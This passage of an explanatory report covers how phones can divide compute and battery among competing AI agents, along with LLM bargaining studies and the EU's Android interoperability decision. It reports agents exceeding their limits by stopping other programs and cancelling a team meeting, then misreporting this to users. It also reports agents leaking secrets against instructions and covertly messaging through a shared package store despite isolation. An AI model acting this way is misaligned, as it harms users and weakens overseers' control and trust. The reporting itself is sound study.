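5. The arbiter chooses at random among the agents that have reported at least one important job, and the winner runs its best one.

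An honest agent has busy and quiet periods, so its debts rise and fall around zero and rarely reach the limit. An agent that always reports a long queue soon reaches the limit and gets a time-out. The debts are only records, and no agent pays anything.

The mechanism guarantees each honest agent a minimum expected value, which Lin and colleagues measure against what the agent would get if it could run the most valuable quarter of its jobs immediately. If jobs lose all their value unless they run at once, an honest agent among four can expect at least 68% of that amount. The guarantee approaches 100% as jobs can wait longer. It holds even if all the other agents conspire against the honest one, apart from a loss per period that becomes negligible over a long run.

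These are mathematical results for a simplified system. The set of agents never changes, each agent receives one new job per period, and every job takes exactly one period. The value of an agent's new jobs follows a fixed pattern and doesn't depend on what came before. Unfinished jobs all have the same chance of expiring in each period. On a phone, the user installs and removes agents, email arrives in bursts, and a job can take from a few seconds to a few hours. Dividing long jobs into pieces of equal length would bring the phone closer to the model, but half an answer usually has much less than half the value of a full one.

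Honest reporting is a safe strategy in this system but not always the best one. An agent with fewer important jobs than its allowance can do better by reporting only the jobs that really matter. This misreporting is harmless because it shortens the queue for everyone.

A more serious limitation on a phone is that the mechanism treats all agents equally. The photo indexer's most valuable quarter of jobs counts as much as the health monitor's top quarter, so fall alarms would still need a separate, higher class. A company that runs three agents would also get three sets of claims. The mechanism therefore suits background agents of similar importance from separate companies.

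Agents can't gain by exaggerating in a plain lottery that ignores all reports, but the lottery wastes turns on agents with nothing important to do. Suppose there are twenty agents, each has an important job in one period out of twenty on average, and half of all waiting jobs expire in each period. The lottery would complete at most 10% of the important jobs, according to a formula that Lin and colleagues derive.

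### Reading priority from the user's actions

An arbiter can avoid many false claims by determining user priority itself rather than asking agents to declare it. The operating system handles taps and spoken commands, so it can record which agent the user has just addressed. It could give that request a marker that grants user priority and expires after, say, a minute, unless the user is still watching the agent work. If the agent passes part of the job to a helper, the helper would use the same marker. The photo indexer would have no marker, so it could not claim user priority however it labeled its work.

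This defence requires the arbiter to distinguish the user's own taps from those that agents simulate. Otherwise one agent could fake user requests for another. Agents can also manipulate the user's own taps. A price watcher could send ten notifications a day with the text "Want to see today's prices?" and gain priority whenever the user opened one. The arbiter could give less weight to taps that follow an agent's own notification, but this would also penalise agents for useful notifications.

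The main objection is that people often want an app to keep working when they aren't touching the phone. One developer complained on the Google Issue Tracker that Android stopped a text-to-speech app while users were listening with the screen off. Google recommended running it as a foreground service, but the developer had already been doing so for years. A health monitor would have the same problem, because someone who has fallen may not tap anything. The user should therefore be able to approve standing exceptions for particular functions. Approving "fall alarm" is safer than approving everything the health monitor does, since its maker could add less urgent functions later.

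### Keeping accounts and limiting urgent work

Cumulative accounting makes repeated exaggeration less useful. The arbiter adds up the processor time, memory and energy that each agent has used over several days, and gives the next free turn to agents that have used less. An agent that gets extra resources on Monday by falsely claiming urgency therefore has lower priority on Tuesday. The total should survive a restart or a reinstallation, and all of a company's agents should share one total so that a new agent doesn't start from zero.

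Accounting for past use can also penalize honest agents. A mail sorter that handled a busy week for the user would rank below a price watcher that had little to do. Excluding work the user directly requested would help, but it would also give agents more reason to pretend that the user was waiting. Accounting therefore works best when the arbiter also infers priority from the user's actions. The arbiter should also gradually discount old use, so that one exceptional week doesn't lower an agent's priority for months.

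Limiting how many jobs an agent can mark as urgent makes the label scarce. If the price watcher can mark only five jobs a day, marking a routine check leaves one fewer label for a sale. The label then shows which of its own jobs the price watcher ranks highest, but not whether its most urgent job matters more than the mail sorter's.

Someone also has to decide how many urgent jobs each agent gets. If developers could buy credits, the agents that earned the most from the user would have the most priority. The operating system's maker could assign the credits, but it would be setting limits for its own competitors. The user has the best claim to decide, although few people would know whether a mail sorter needs five urgent jobs a day or fifty. Past use is an obvious guide, but agents can inflate it if they know it will determine their future limits.

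*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) points out that setting agents' starting budgets in an artificial money system requires knowing how much they typically value the resource. It also warns that records from an earlier system are unreliable if agents could manipulate that system.

A reasonable starting point would be to give every company the same small allowance, which the user could raise for an agent they rely on. Emergencies need a separate allowance because the phone shouldn't ignore a health monitor's sixth alarm, even if the first five were false and the monitor may need a better detector.

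### Random audits and penalties

Audits let the arbiter trust most claims and check only a few. Dai and colleagues study a system in which the arbiter gives a resource to one agent at a time and can afterwards spend effort to find out how much the winner really valued it. By then the winner has already used the resource, so the arbiter can penalize a false claim only by treating that agent worse in later rounds. In their method, the arbiter decides when to audit based on what it has learned about each agent, and agents can flag estimates they think are biased.

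By the paper's formula, going from a thousand decisions to a million would only about double the number of audits this requires, and the total loss from bad decisions wouldn't grow with the number of decisions. Doubling the number of agents, however, would multiply the audits by about eight. The method also extends to audits that are sometimes wrong. Like the scheduling mechanism without money, it assumes that each agent's needs follow a stable pattern and that agents care about future rounds.

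On a phone, an audit might check whether a sale really ended at noon, or whether the user opened an urgent result soon after it arrived. Neither check is conclusive, because a shop can extend its sale and the user may have been driving when the result came.

Rare audits also require large penalties. If a false claim gains an agent 10 seconds of NPU time and the arbiter audits 5% of claims, the penalty must exceed 200 seconds for lying to lose the agent time on average. If 2% of audits of honest claims wrongly find them false, an agent that made 100 honest claims would face about five audits and have about a one in ten chance of being penalized. More frequent audits would allow smaller penalties, but each audit uses energy the arbiter is trying to save.

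The penalty must also match what the agent stands to gain. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tried a penalty that grows with the square of the exaggeration. It reduced the average exaggeration from 0.218 to 0.070, but 51.6% of the eligible agents still moved past the cutoff. Near a cutoff, a slight exaggeration incurs almost no penalty and can win a whole place. If a place is worth 0.05 and the penalty is exactly the square of the exaggeration, an agent benefits from any exaggeration below about 0.22 that wins it the place.

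They then cancelled the benefit of being selected, so that only accuracy affected the payoff. In a separate test where agents could look up the expected payoff of each possible report, the proportion that crossed the cutoff fell from 75.3% to 2.1%. Adding a charge for the harm to other agents lowered it to 0.8%. But the version without that charge reproduced the honest selection more often (92.5% of cases versus 85.5%), so the simpler rule may be good enough.

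An arbiter can cancel the benefit of exaggerating only if it can measure that benefit. A phone's arbiter has no access to a price-watching agent's commission, which could make exaggeration profitable again. The test also depended on calculating the agents' payoffs for them. An operating system would have to do the same, in a way that developers could understand and trust.

Penalties for inaccurate forecasts would often punish honest agents. In the coding experiments by Bai and colleagues, every model underestimated how many tokens it would need, though it had nothing to gain from doing so. If the arbiter penalised agents for exceeding their forecasts, they would learn to ask for too much. It is fairer to charge an agent for the larger of what it reserves and what it uses. An agent that pads its forecast is then charged for the excess, while one that honestly overruns is charged only for what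 it used.

Even a deserved penalty affects the user. If the arbiter moves a mail sorter that falsely claimed urgency to the back of the queue for a week, the user's mail gets sorted late because of something the sorter's developer did. Short time-outs do less damage than long bans, and the arbiter can apply them only to background work, so that the agent still answers promptly when the user asks it something. If an agent repeatedly makes false claims, the arbiter could ignore its declarations of urgency and rely on the user's actions instead.

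## How language-model agents behave when they compete for a resource

Most defences against gaming are designed for agents that make their claims independently. But language-model agents can talk to one another, remember which agent gave way last time and trade favours. If the arbiter lets them do this, their private agreements may determine which agent gets the resource first, whatever the official rule is.

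### Bargaining for time on one machine

The most detailed evidence comes from the SCARCE experiment by Kumar and colleagues, in which five coding agents share one machine. Each agent has to rebuild a program from its executable and documentation, without the source code. It can find out what the program does only by running it, so it needs time on the machine. In the basic setting, an agent has 25 minutes and 1,000 credits for each task and works through up to four unrelated tasks in a row.

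The agents divide the machine's time like this:

1. Each agent states which place in the queue it wants, for how long, and how many credits it bids.
2. It explains its reasons to the others.
3. It can send private messages, which the recipients may ignore.
4. Every agent votes on a complete order, and the scheduler follows the result. Each agent that gets a slot pays its own bid, whatever its place.

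Bids are public, but agents are instructed to keep their remaining time and credits secret. Waiting in the queue counts against an agent's deadline. The researchers didn't count negotiating time because agents otherwise sometimes treated negotiation as lost time and stayed out of it.

The designers set several other conditions too. They capped each slot at 300 seconds, so agents had to renegotiate often. The instructions made the bid the main basis for the order. The agents came up with promises about future rounds themselves, but the designers set up the program that condensed old rounds for the agents' memory to keep those promises almost word for word, along with any rule for breaking ties.

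Kumar and colleagues examined more than 1,500 recorded runs. A language model proposed over 30 types of behaviour, which the researchers cut down to 21:

| Group | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Reference points | Highest price first; sticking to an early figure; claims that cost nothing and that nobody can check |
| Concessions | Returning favours; trading one advantage for another; giving way for the group's benefit; reopening a settled order |
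| Coalitions | Forming one; staying loyal to it at a cost; shutting others out |
| Social influence | Telling rivals different things to divide them; protecting a reputation; following the majority |
| Urgency | Nearest deadline first; claiming urgency when the deadline is already lost |
| Scheduling habits | First come, first served; shortest job first; jobs likely to fail go last |
| Running the talks | Bargaining over several rounds; making or citing rules; dropping points not worth arguing about |

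Three language models then labelled each round. The eight models under test differed sharply, as these shares of rounds in the first task show:

| Model | Returning favours | Forming a coalition | Protecting a reputation | Shutting others out | Making or citing rules | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 19% | 14% | 30% | 2% | 19% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 10% | 10% | 3% | 7% | 32% |
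| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 27% | 6% | – | 5% | 26% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 16% | 1% | 6% | 5% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | – | – | – | – | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | – | – | – | 14% |
| Haiku 4.5 | – | – | – | – | 2% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4% | – | – | – | – | 15% |

Only the top four, which are the newest large models, built lasting relationships to any extent. Recency can't fully explain this, because GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, is also recent but formed none, even when given more time to reason. The example phone's shared model has 3 billion parameters, compared with about 120 billion for gpt-oss-120b. Agents that use the phone's model would therefore probably fall back on simple habits such as shortest job first, but an agent whose model runs in the cloud could already bargain.

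### Promises, rules and money

Agents sometimes kept a bargain when breaking it would have benefited them. In one GLM-5.3 run, an agent had promised to support another at their next exact tie. They later tied when both bid 350 credits for 240 seconds. The agent that owed the favour argued in its messages for going first, but voted for the other agent and so accepted a wait of up to four more minutes. One agent justified such a vote by writing that a commitment must hold even when keeping it means giving something up.

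This behaviour depended on memory. When GLM-5.3 agents could remember only the current round, they never returned favours, formed coalitions or protected a reputation. This is partly true by definition, since an agent can't return a favour it doesn't remember. But they could still have talked about alliances and didn't, so the alliance talk among agents with longer memories was probably more than a friendly manner of speaking.

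The arrangements also weakened over time as agents moved from favours to bidding wars. The median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits between the first and last quarters of the GLM-5.3 runs, and from 300 to 875 for Kimi K3. The design may have encouraged this, because after each task agents received a report in which they were urged to drop any strategy that hadn't finished the job.

Agents made rules as well as deals. A group of Kimi K3 agents agreed to settle equal bids by the shorter slot, then by the nearer deadline, then by seniority. One of them even turned down first place because only seniority, the weakest of the three, favoured it. But the same rules later caused trouble when two agents tied at 1,000 credits:

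| | Slot needed | Time left before its deadline | Use of a shorter slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 150 s | 152 s | None, because its test has to run to the end |
| Agent B | 120 s | About 225 s | Some, because it saves partial results |

Running A first gives A its full 150 seconds and leaves B about 75, for 225 useful seconds. The agreed rule puts B first, which leaves A with 32 seconds it can't use, so only 120 seconds are useful. A pointed this out, and B replied that it had once accepted losing its place to A under the same rule.

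When bids could change during the talks, the share of votes that made or cited rules rose from 33% in the first task to 73% in the third. With fixed bids, the share fell from 48% to 37%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that rebidding becomes tiresome enough to make a standing rule attractive.

Some coalitions worked against outsiders. With three of the models, in 2% to 6% of rounds, agents favoured an ally over a rival whose request was very similar. Only agents running on GLM-5.2 told rivals different stories to keep them apart, in under 1% of rounds.

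The researchers also gave one agent in each group 1,500 credits instead of 1,000. With GLM-5.3, the richer agent took first place in 45% of the rounds it entered while it had more than two thirds of its credits, and in 11% once it had less than a third. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the richer agent won 84% of rounds at first and still won 53% when it was nearly out of credits. The study's main text describes a larger budget as an early advantage that fades, which is based on the GLM-5.3 result and doesn't hold for GPT-5.6 Luna, so an arbiter that hands out credits shouldn't assume that richer agents will waste them.

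Bids were also a poor guide to urgency. In the first task, GLM-5.3 agents that were short of time bid 101 credits on average, while those with more time bid 46. By the third task the order had reversed. Agents short of time bid 70 and the others bid 225, apparently because agents that could no longer finish stopped competing. In the fourth task the two groups bid about the same. A low bid can therefore mean either that a job can wait or that it can no longer be finished.

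No agent of any model finished rebuilding a program in the first task, so these results mostly show which agents got the machine, not whether they shared it well. Some GLM-5.3 agents with no time left also speculated that they were in a test, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

### Using up a shared supply

Agents can also compete without communicating, by drawing on the same supply. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, groups of language-model agents managed a renewable resource, and most groups failed to preserve it. Two studies from 2026 examine when this happens.

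In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran groups of four agents that shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. All four agents in a group used the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Each agent had to keep its own electricity supply going, and could store energy, contribute to the reserve, draw on it or cut its own use. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce later supply for the whole group, but no instruction to cooperate. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken.

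The reserve refilled itself each day according to a formula often used for fish stocks:

refill = *r* × *S* × (1 − *S* ÷ *K*)

Here *S* is the energy in the reserve, *K* is its capacity of 60 kWh and *r* sets the speed. The refill is largest when the reserve is half full, and it stops when the reserve is empty. After using their own energy, the four agents together needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve. The researchers held that constant and changed only *r*:

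| Largest possible refill per round | Average shortfall below the half-full level |
|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | None |
| 11 kWh | None to 0.5% |
| 10 kWh | 13% to 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% to 58% |

The first two rows are the controls, which show that the prompt alone didn't make agents drain the reserve. In the scarcest condition, 29 of 30 runs practically emptied it. Agents then had to take electricity from the grid instead, and they took at least 93% of it in the second half of the run.

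Under the refill formula, saving about 1.8 kWh a round would have kept the reserve roughly level. That is less than 5% of the four agents' night-time demand of 40 kWh. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what a planner acting for the whole group would do, and what four purely selfish optimisers would do. Both preserved the reserve if each round counted for 95% as much as the one before. At 90%, the selfish optimisers drained it about as badly as the language models did. So selfishness alone doesn't explain the result, and the models behaved as if they cared too little about later rounds. The experiment doesn't show whether they were short-sighted or understood the refill formula poorly.

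More reasoning helped only one model. Gemini's shortfall fell from 46% to 10%, while GPT's and Grok's didn't improve.

The same incentive applies to a phone battery, although these thresholds don't, because a battery doesn't refill faster when it is half full. If four agents draw on one daily allowance of 1.9 watt-hours, an agent that holds back leaves more for the others and has no guarantee of benefiting. Giving each agent a separate budget removes most of that problem without requiring foresight from the agents.

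*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of group size. Running hundreds of language models for many rounds is expensive, so three small models instead wrote strategies in plain language and then turned them into code. These fixed programs are the study's "agents". Half of the 9,216 strategies came from prompts that stressed the agent's own interest, and half from prompts that stressed the group's. The programs played three games of 20 rounds in groups of up to 256. In one game, they chose between light and heavy use of a shared stock, which would be permanently destroyed if they all chose heavy use in the same round.

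The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of others who had done better:

| Game | Share of achievable benefit, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% |
| Paying into a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster that needs enough contributors | 57% | 23% |

In the larger groups, selfish prompts took over in every game. A small group can by chance consist entirely of cooperators and do so well that others copy it, but this hardly ever happens in a group of 64. Even without selfish prompts, Gemini's strategies reached only about half the possible benefit from the shared stock in groups of 64.

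Most phones run a handful of agents, so the results for groups of four are the closer match. Those results are encouraging, since the shared stock mostly survived. The larger groups are more like a cloud service that thousands of people's agents use at once. On a phone or in the cloud, real agents could revise their strategies while competing, which these programs couldn't.

### Agents that hold on to a resource or take it by force

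Kumar and colleagues mention two further failures, each described first-hand in a separate source. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how the coding company Cursor first let agents of equal rank organise themselves. The agents claimed tasks in a shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

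Cursor then dropped the locks and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but agents began avoiding hard tasks and making small, safe edits. Cursor finally solved the problem by having some agents plan and assign tasks while others carried them out. Leases would have fixed the forgotten locks but would not have stopped agents from avoiding hard tasks. Lin's account is a company's report of its own experience, without a controlled comparison, and all the agents were working toward one goal.

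The other, more alarming failure appears in *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents a task that needed something another running program already held, such as graphics memory, a file lock or a meeting room. The agent could stop the other program but had not been told whether it was allowed to. The tests covered 268 such conflicts and 17 models. Before accepting each case, the researchers checked that the task worked when the resource was free and failed when it wasn't.

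In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its task and the other program failed. The rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61% for Qwen3.8-Max, both running in Anthropic's Claude Code. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 65% of runs. They interfered deliberately in 69% of those runs and in 36% of the others. In one example, an agent that needed a room for eight cancelled a team's regular meeting and told the user only that the booking had succeeded.

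Asking agents to leave existing work alone lowered the rate by just 6 percentage points. Agents that deliberately displaced another program and finished their own task left both the conflict and the interference out of their final answer 32% of the time.

The other program failed much more often when it held a lock or reservation (55% of runs) than when sharing would only have slowed the task down (14%). An arbiter might therefore prevent some damage by putting agents in a queue with an expected waiting time instead of returning an error, as it does now, though nobody seems to have tested this.

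The benchmark is a stress test with no user available to answer questions, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Phones also stop one app from ending another, but on a laptop, a coding agent often runs with the user's permissions and could shut down the photo indexer. Neither device has such a barrier to protect a calendar or restaurant booking from an agent with access to the account. In the 20 everyday cases of this kind, the other commitment was broken in 27% of runs.

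### Should agents negotiate or only submit requests?

The best argument for negotiation is that agents have information the arbiter lacks. In the tie between agents A and B, the right order depended on whether each could use part of a slot, and the arbiter could not infer this from the bids or slot lengths. In another SCARCE round, the highest bidder, which had almost three minutes to spare, gave way after an agent with less than a second to spare described its position. Negotiation also lets agents handle cases that no designer foresaw.

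However, negotiation on a phone takes time and energy, which SCARCE did not count. If three agents on the example phone each write two messages of 150 tokens, at 20 tokens a second, they occupy the NPU for 45 seconds, nine times as long as the whole coffee-machine answer. This also uses about 260 joules, so 26 such negotiations would use up the agents' entire daily energy budget.

A more basic objection is that the user never agreed to these debts between agents and probably doesn't know they exist. If the mail sorter owes the price watcher a favour and repays it just before the user's flight, the agents have kept their agreement, but the user gets the gate change late. A newly installed agent would start without allies, and one with a cheaper model might never gain any. Standing deals to take turns also resemble bid-rigging, in which companies agree on who will win each contract, and would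 undermine payments designed to reward honesty.

Private messages can also leak information. In the published SCARCE exchanges, agents told one another their remaining time, sometimes to a tenth of a second, although their instructions forbade it. On a phone, a mail-sorting agent arguing for priority might mention the medical appointment that makes a message urgent.

No study has tested negotiation against a central scheduler on the same work, and Kumar and colleagues list this among their open questions. Cursor's switch to planners is the closest available comparison. The planner in the energy study preserved the reserve, but it was a calculation that used complete information about the system, and the agents it outperformed could not communicate.

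*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations bring agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. It warns that conflicting incentives cause new failures in shared environments. A phone with agents from several companies is such an environment, except that its operating system can enforce the rules directly.

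For a phone, requests are a better default than negotiation, provided each request includes the information agents would otherwise have to argue about. This could be the time needed, the shortest useful slot, the deadline and whether the work can pause. With those four facts, the arbiter would have put A ahead of B immediately. Agents could still misstate them, as they can in a negotiation, but with requests the arbiter could compare each claim with what the agent later did.

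Agents can still safely negotiate in some cases. If a price watcher sends ten helpers to ten shops, the helpers all serve the same request, so they can divide their share among themselves in any way. An agent could also offer its turn to another, as long as the arbiter records the swap and the user's requests still come first.

Agents can still communicate, however, when they have no message channel. Kumar and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into an incident at OpenAI, where about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. The agents used a shared store of software packages as a message board and invented signals such as HOLD and VETO to control the files in it. To restrict agents to making requests, an arbiter would also have to monitor the folders, clipboards and calendars that they can all write to.

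## When the operating system's maker also supplies an agent

Any sharing rule works only if the arbiter applies it evenly, but the company that writes the arbiter may profit from favoring its own agent. Google, for example, makes both Android and Gemini, an agent that competes with other companies' agents on Android phones.

Suppose the maker of the example phone's operating system releases a shopping agent to compete with the price watcher. If the arbiter lets the maker's agent interrupt a 10-second background prompt but makes the price watcher wait for the prompt to finish, the maker's agent produces its first word about the coffee machine in 2 seconds, while the price watcher takes 12. The user can't see the queue, so they will probably conclude that the price watcher is slow.

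The maker could also keep its own model loaded, while users of a rival's agent wait for that agent's model to load. It could let its own agent check prices overnight and have the answer ready before the user asks. Or it could reserve the wake word for its own agent, so the user has to unlock the phone and open an app to reach the rival.

Some of these differences could be accidental, because the engineers who tune an arbiter have their own company's agent at hand to test it with. The maker may also have a legitimate security reason to give only a few programs deep access, since each one gives attackers another way in. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a restriction is meant to protect the device or to favour the maker's own agent.

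On 23 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) announced its finding that Google gave rival services, such as shopping and sports, less prominence in its search results than its own. According to PPC Land, the decision names nine favoured Google services and accounts for €460 million of that day's €890 million in fines. The case concerns search ranking rather than Android's scheduler, so it doesn't show how Android treats agents, but it makes it hard to rely on Google's restraint alone.

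### The European decision on Android

A week earlier, on 16 July 2026, the Commission had issued a decision on agents on Android phones (case DMA.100220). The decision applies the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that regulates "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(7) requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to the hardware and software features that Android controls.

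The decision is binding, but it doesn't accuse Google of breaking the law. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that this type of procedure specifies how a company must comply and can't lead to fines. A fine would require a separate investigation.

The European Commission says many key features are almost exclusively available to Gemini, including starting an agent by voice, acting inside other apps and reading the user's context. These are differences in access. The Commission's public summary includes no measurements showing whether Android also runs Gemini faster than a rival.

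The decision covers 11 features in four groups: ways to start an agent, information about the user's situation, actions in apps and settings, and access to resources. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a commentary on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, counts 12. The difference seems to arise because the commentary still counts access to Google's own services as a separate item, as the April draft did. The Commission now lists access to Gmail, Calendar and other Google apps under actions in apps.

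For every feature, Google has to give other agents free access that is as effective as its own, without extra settings or other obstacles. An agent doesn't have to be the phone's default assistant to qualify. When Google adds a function to one of these features for its own agents, it has to offer the function to others at the same time.

The rules also cover Android phones from other manufacturers, and Google is not allowed to pass the work on to those companies. This could be difficult to enforce. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One, and One for None*, a commentary on the draft, notes that Google had to offer users a choice of browser and search engine from 2024, but argued that it didn't control how manufacturers introduced the choice. Full implementation took another year.

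### The three resource features

The first resource feature is access to the models built into Android, including Google's Gemini Nano models. Other companies' agents must get the same access to these models, and the same performance from them, as Google's services get. Google could comply by relaxing AICore's quotas and foreground-only rule for everyone or by applying them to its own agents too.

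The Commission describes these models as ones that Google already makes accessible to other companies. If Google built a better model and reserved it for Gemini, a rival might have to argue that the model was a new function of an existing feature. The summary doesn't settle that case, which could matter more than equal treatment on the older models.

The second feature lets companies install and run their own models under the same hardware and background conditions as Google's. Companies can also share a model with other apps. If the price watcher's maker offered its model to three other agents, the phone could hold one copy for all four, which weakens the memory argument for relying on Google's model alone.

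The wording of this requirement became looser between the draft and the decision. According to Wolters Kluwer, the draft would have given outside apps the same privileged programming interfaces that AICore uses, or equivalents. The final text gives them the same functions that AICore's models have, except those "available only to internal operating system components". Google designs those components, so it has some influence over how much the exception covers.

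If a rival could lock its model in memory, as AICore does, the two models would fill all 4 GB available on the example phone and leave no room for a KV cache. Otherwise, the rival's agent would often have to load its model while the user waited.

The third feature is background execution. Outside apps must get the same access to it as Google's apps, under rules that are "transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory". AICore's undisclosed quotas would be hard to reconcile with "transparent" and "precise".

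In *European Commission* (2026), a critical post on Daring Fireball, the technology writer John Gruber interprets this as a right to run in the background without limit. He reasons that Gemini runs as much as Google sees fit, so rivals must be free to run as much as they see fit. But the Commission's summary requires equal access under common rules, which allows a strict limit if Gemini must obey it too. A daily energy budget for every agent would probably comply, but not if Gemini were exempt.

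Under the April draft, if Google gave its own apps preferential treatment in memory or execution, users also had to be able to transfer those privileges to another company's app, according to Wolters Kluwer. This is a sensible way to handle a privilege that only one agent can have. If the phone has room to lock only one model in memory, the user could choose which company's model to keep there.

### Wake words, sensors and the screen

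Google also has to let other companies' agents use the low-power chip that listens for wake words, even when the display is off or the phone is saving battery. The rule applies only to phones that already have the chip. The draft rule let the chip's capacity limit how many wake words could run at once but set no minimum, so a phone with room for two would apparently have complied.

Rivals get the same access as Google to live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers, under the same consent conditions. The Association for Competitive Technology, which represents small app developers, objected to this part of the draft. ACT (2026) points out that the Commission had noted that Google's services benefit from "reduced consent processes and privacy indicators". Equal treatment could mean giving everyone the same reduced checks or applying the full checks to Google too, and the second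 would protect the user better.

Google also has to open up screen automation, in which an agent operates apps in a virtual window. Android's system for this is called Computer Control, and Google currently reserves it for its own services.

### Equal access when there isn't enough

*DMA.100220*, the European Commission's consultation page for the draft, set a goal for agents to run with "high levels of performance, availability and responsiveness". A phone can't provide that to every agent at once. ACT asked what Android should do when requests exceed the device's capacity. In answer to a related question about the cost of phones, the Commission said the measures require nothing beyond what a device can already sustain. That limits the total a device must provide but leaves open how to divide it.

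Suppose Google's agent may use 1.9 watt-hours a day on the example phone, a tenth of the battery, and the user installs three rival agents. Giving each rival the same allowance raises the total to 7.6 watt-hours, or 40% of a full charge. Keeping the total at 1.9 watt-hours leaves each agent with 0.475 watt-hours, enough to run a 4-watt model for about seven minutes. Both arrangements treat the companies equally, but the first drains the battery faster, and the second cuts the agent that the user relies on most to a quarter of its former budget, possibly for the benefit of three that the user rarely opens.

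Rules that apply equally to every agent can also favor the maker's own. If the wake-word chip has three places and the arbiter assigns them in order of registration, a preinstalled agent always gets one. Assigning them by past use favors the agent that had the wake word to itself for years. A rule that unloads every private model after a minute applies to all companies, but doesn't affect an agent that uses the permanently loaded system model.

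Even a small preference in scheduling can have a large effect on a busy phone. Suppose the arbiter has two priority classes for background work, doesn't interrupt running jobs, and receives requests at random times. Standard queueing theory then gives a simple ratio between the average waits of the two classes:

lower-class wait ÷ higher-class wait = 1 ÷ (1 − fraction of time the NPU is busy)

| Time the NPU is busy | How much longer the lower class waits |
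|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times as long |
| 50% | 2 times as long |
| 80% | 5 times as long |
| 90% | 10 times as long |

A developer who tests an agent on a nearly idle phone would therefore hardly notice that Google's agent ranks higher, while users with several busy agents would notice long delays. The rule that causes this could give priority to agents that came with the phone, or to those that use the system model, without mentioning Google.

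The cause of these delays is also hard to trace. Wolters Kluwer cites computer science research in which programs with formally equal access to shared hardware performed unequally because of how their workloads interacted. A rival's agent may be slow because the arbiter ranks it lower, because its model uses more memory bandwidth or because the phone is hot. Google can check the scheduler's records, but the rival and the Commission start with much less information.

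The Commission's earlier decision on Apple's iPhone software specified latency and bandwidth for one wireless feature. The Android draft had fewer such figures. The final decision also relies less on named programming interfaces and more on results, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate*. An outsider can check a named interface by calling it and comparing its behaviour with the documentation, but checking results requires testing agents side by side.

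"Equally effective" is probably most workable if it means that two agents making the same kind of request in the same circumstances should expect the same wait, regardless of which company made each agent. The user could still rank one above the other. Urgent functions could also have priority, as long as the arbiter defines them by what they do, so that any company's fall alarm goes ahead of any company's photo index. The operating system maker's agent would have the same kind of budget and go through the same queue as other agents.

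This standard requires a comparison, and if Google had no agent that monitored the user's breathing, there would be no Google request to compare with the health monitor's. Apple, which wrote to the Commission as a maker of operating systems, argued that the draft was legally wrong to extend access beyond the uses a gatekeeper pursues with its own services. On that view, the health monitor's maker might have no claim to all-day background time unless Google offered something similar.

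The Commission had already taken a different position in its decision on Apple. It found that Article 6(7) doesn't limit what other companies may use a feature for, as long as the feature is available to the gatekeeper or the gatekeeper uses it. This seems the better rule for users, because otherwise rivals could only copy what the gatekeeper had already done. But the rule doesn't determine how much battery power a new use should get.

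### The dispute over security, battery life and incentives

Google objects mainly on security grounds. *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Google's warning that giving outside apps deep system permissions would bypass hardware safeguards and risk a catastrophe. When the Commission opened the case in January, Google's Clare Kelly told Android Authority (2026) that such rules often reflect competitors' grievances more than consumers' interests. Google also says Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

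The risk is real for agents that act inside other apps. ACT warned that a compromised agent with screen automation could extract data or make payments, and asked who would be liable if an agent made a wrong purchase in a small developer's app. The European Commission replied that users must consent to each kind of access, that EU privacy and cybersecurity law still applies, and that Google may take strictly necessary and proportionate security measures. Consent is the weakest of these protections, since few users can judge whether an agent will resist malicious instructions on a web page.

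Security is a less convincing reason to give rivals less processor time. If the price watcher already has permission to run, making it wait 12 seconds instead of 2 doesn't protect anyone's data.

The objections about battery life apply more directly to resource sharing. ACT argued that nothing in the draft let Android account for battery power or overheating, or reserve capacity for small developers who didn't qualify for the new access. It also argued that if Android reduced its own services to make room for rivals, the whole phone could become worse to use, and people might install fewer apps. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, makes a similar prediction (ITIF, 2026).

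Gruber adds that AI companies could run demanding models on the phone to save money on servers. The user's battery would then supply the energy. But Google also pays for servers, so it has the same incentive with Gemini. A published limit for every agent, including Google's, would address this incentive better than a limit for rivals only. According to the Commission, nothing rules out such a limit, although whether the battery lasts will depend on how well Google designs it.

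The third dispute is about incentives to innovate. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026) argues that the measures encourage free-riding on models that Google paid to develop. It also says the general requirements amount to public-utility regulation. Google must provide the access for free, so it can't recover the cost from the rivals that benefit.

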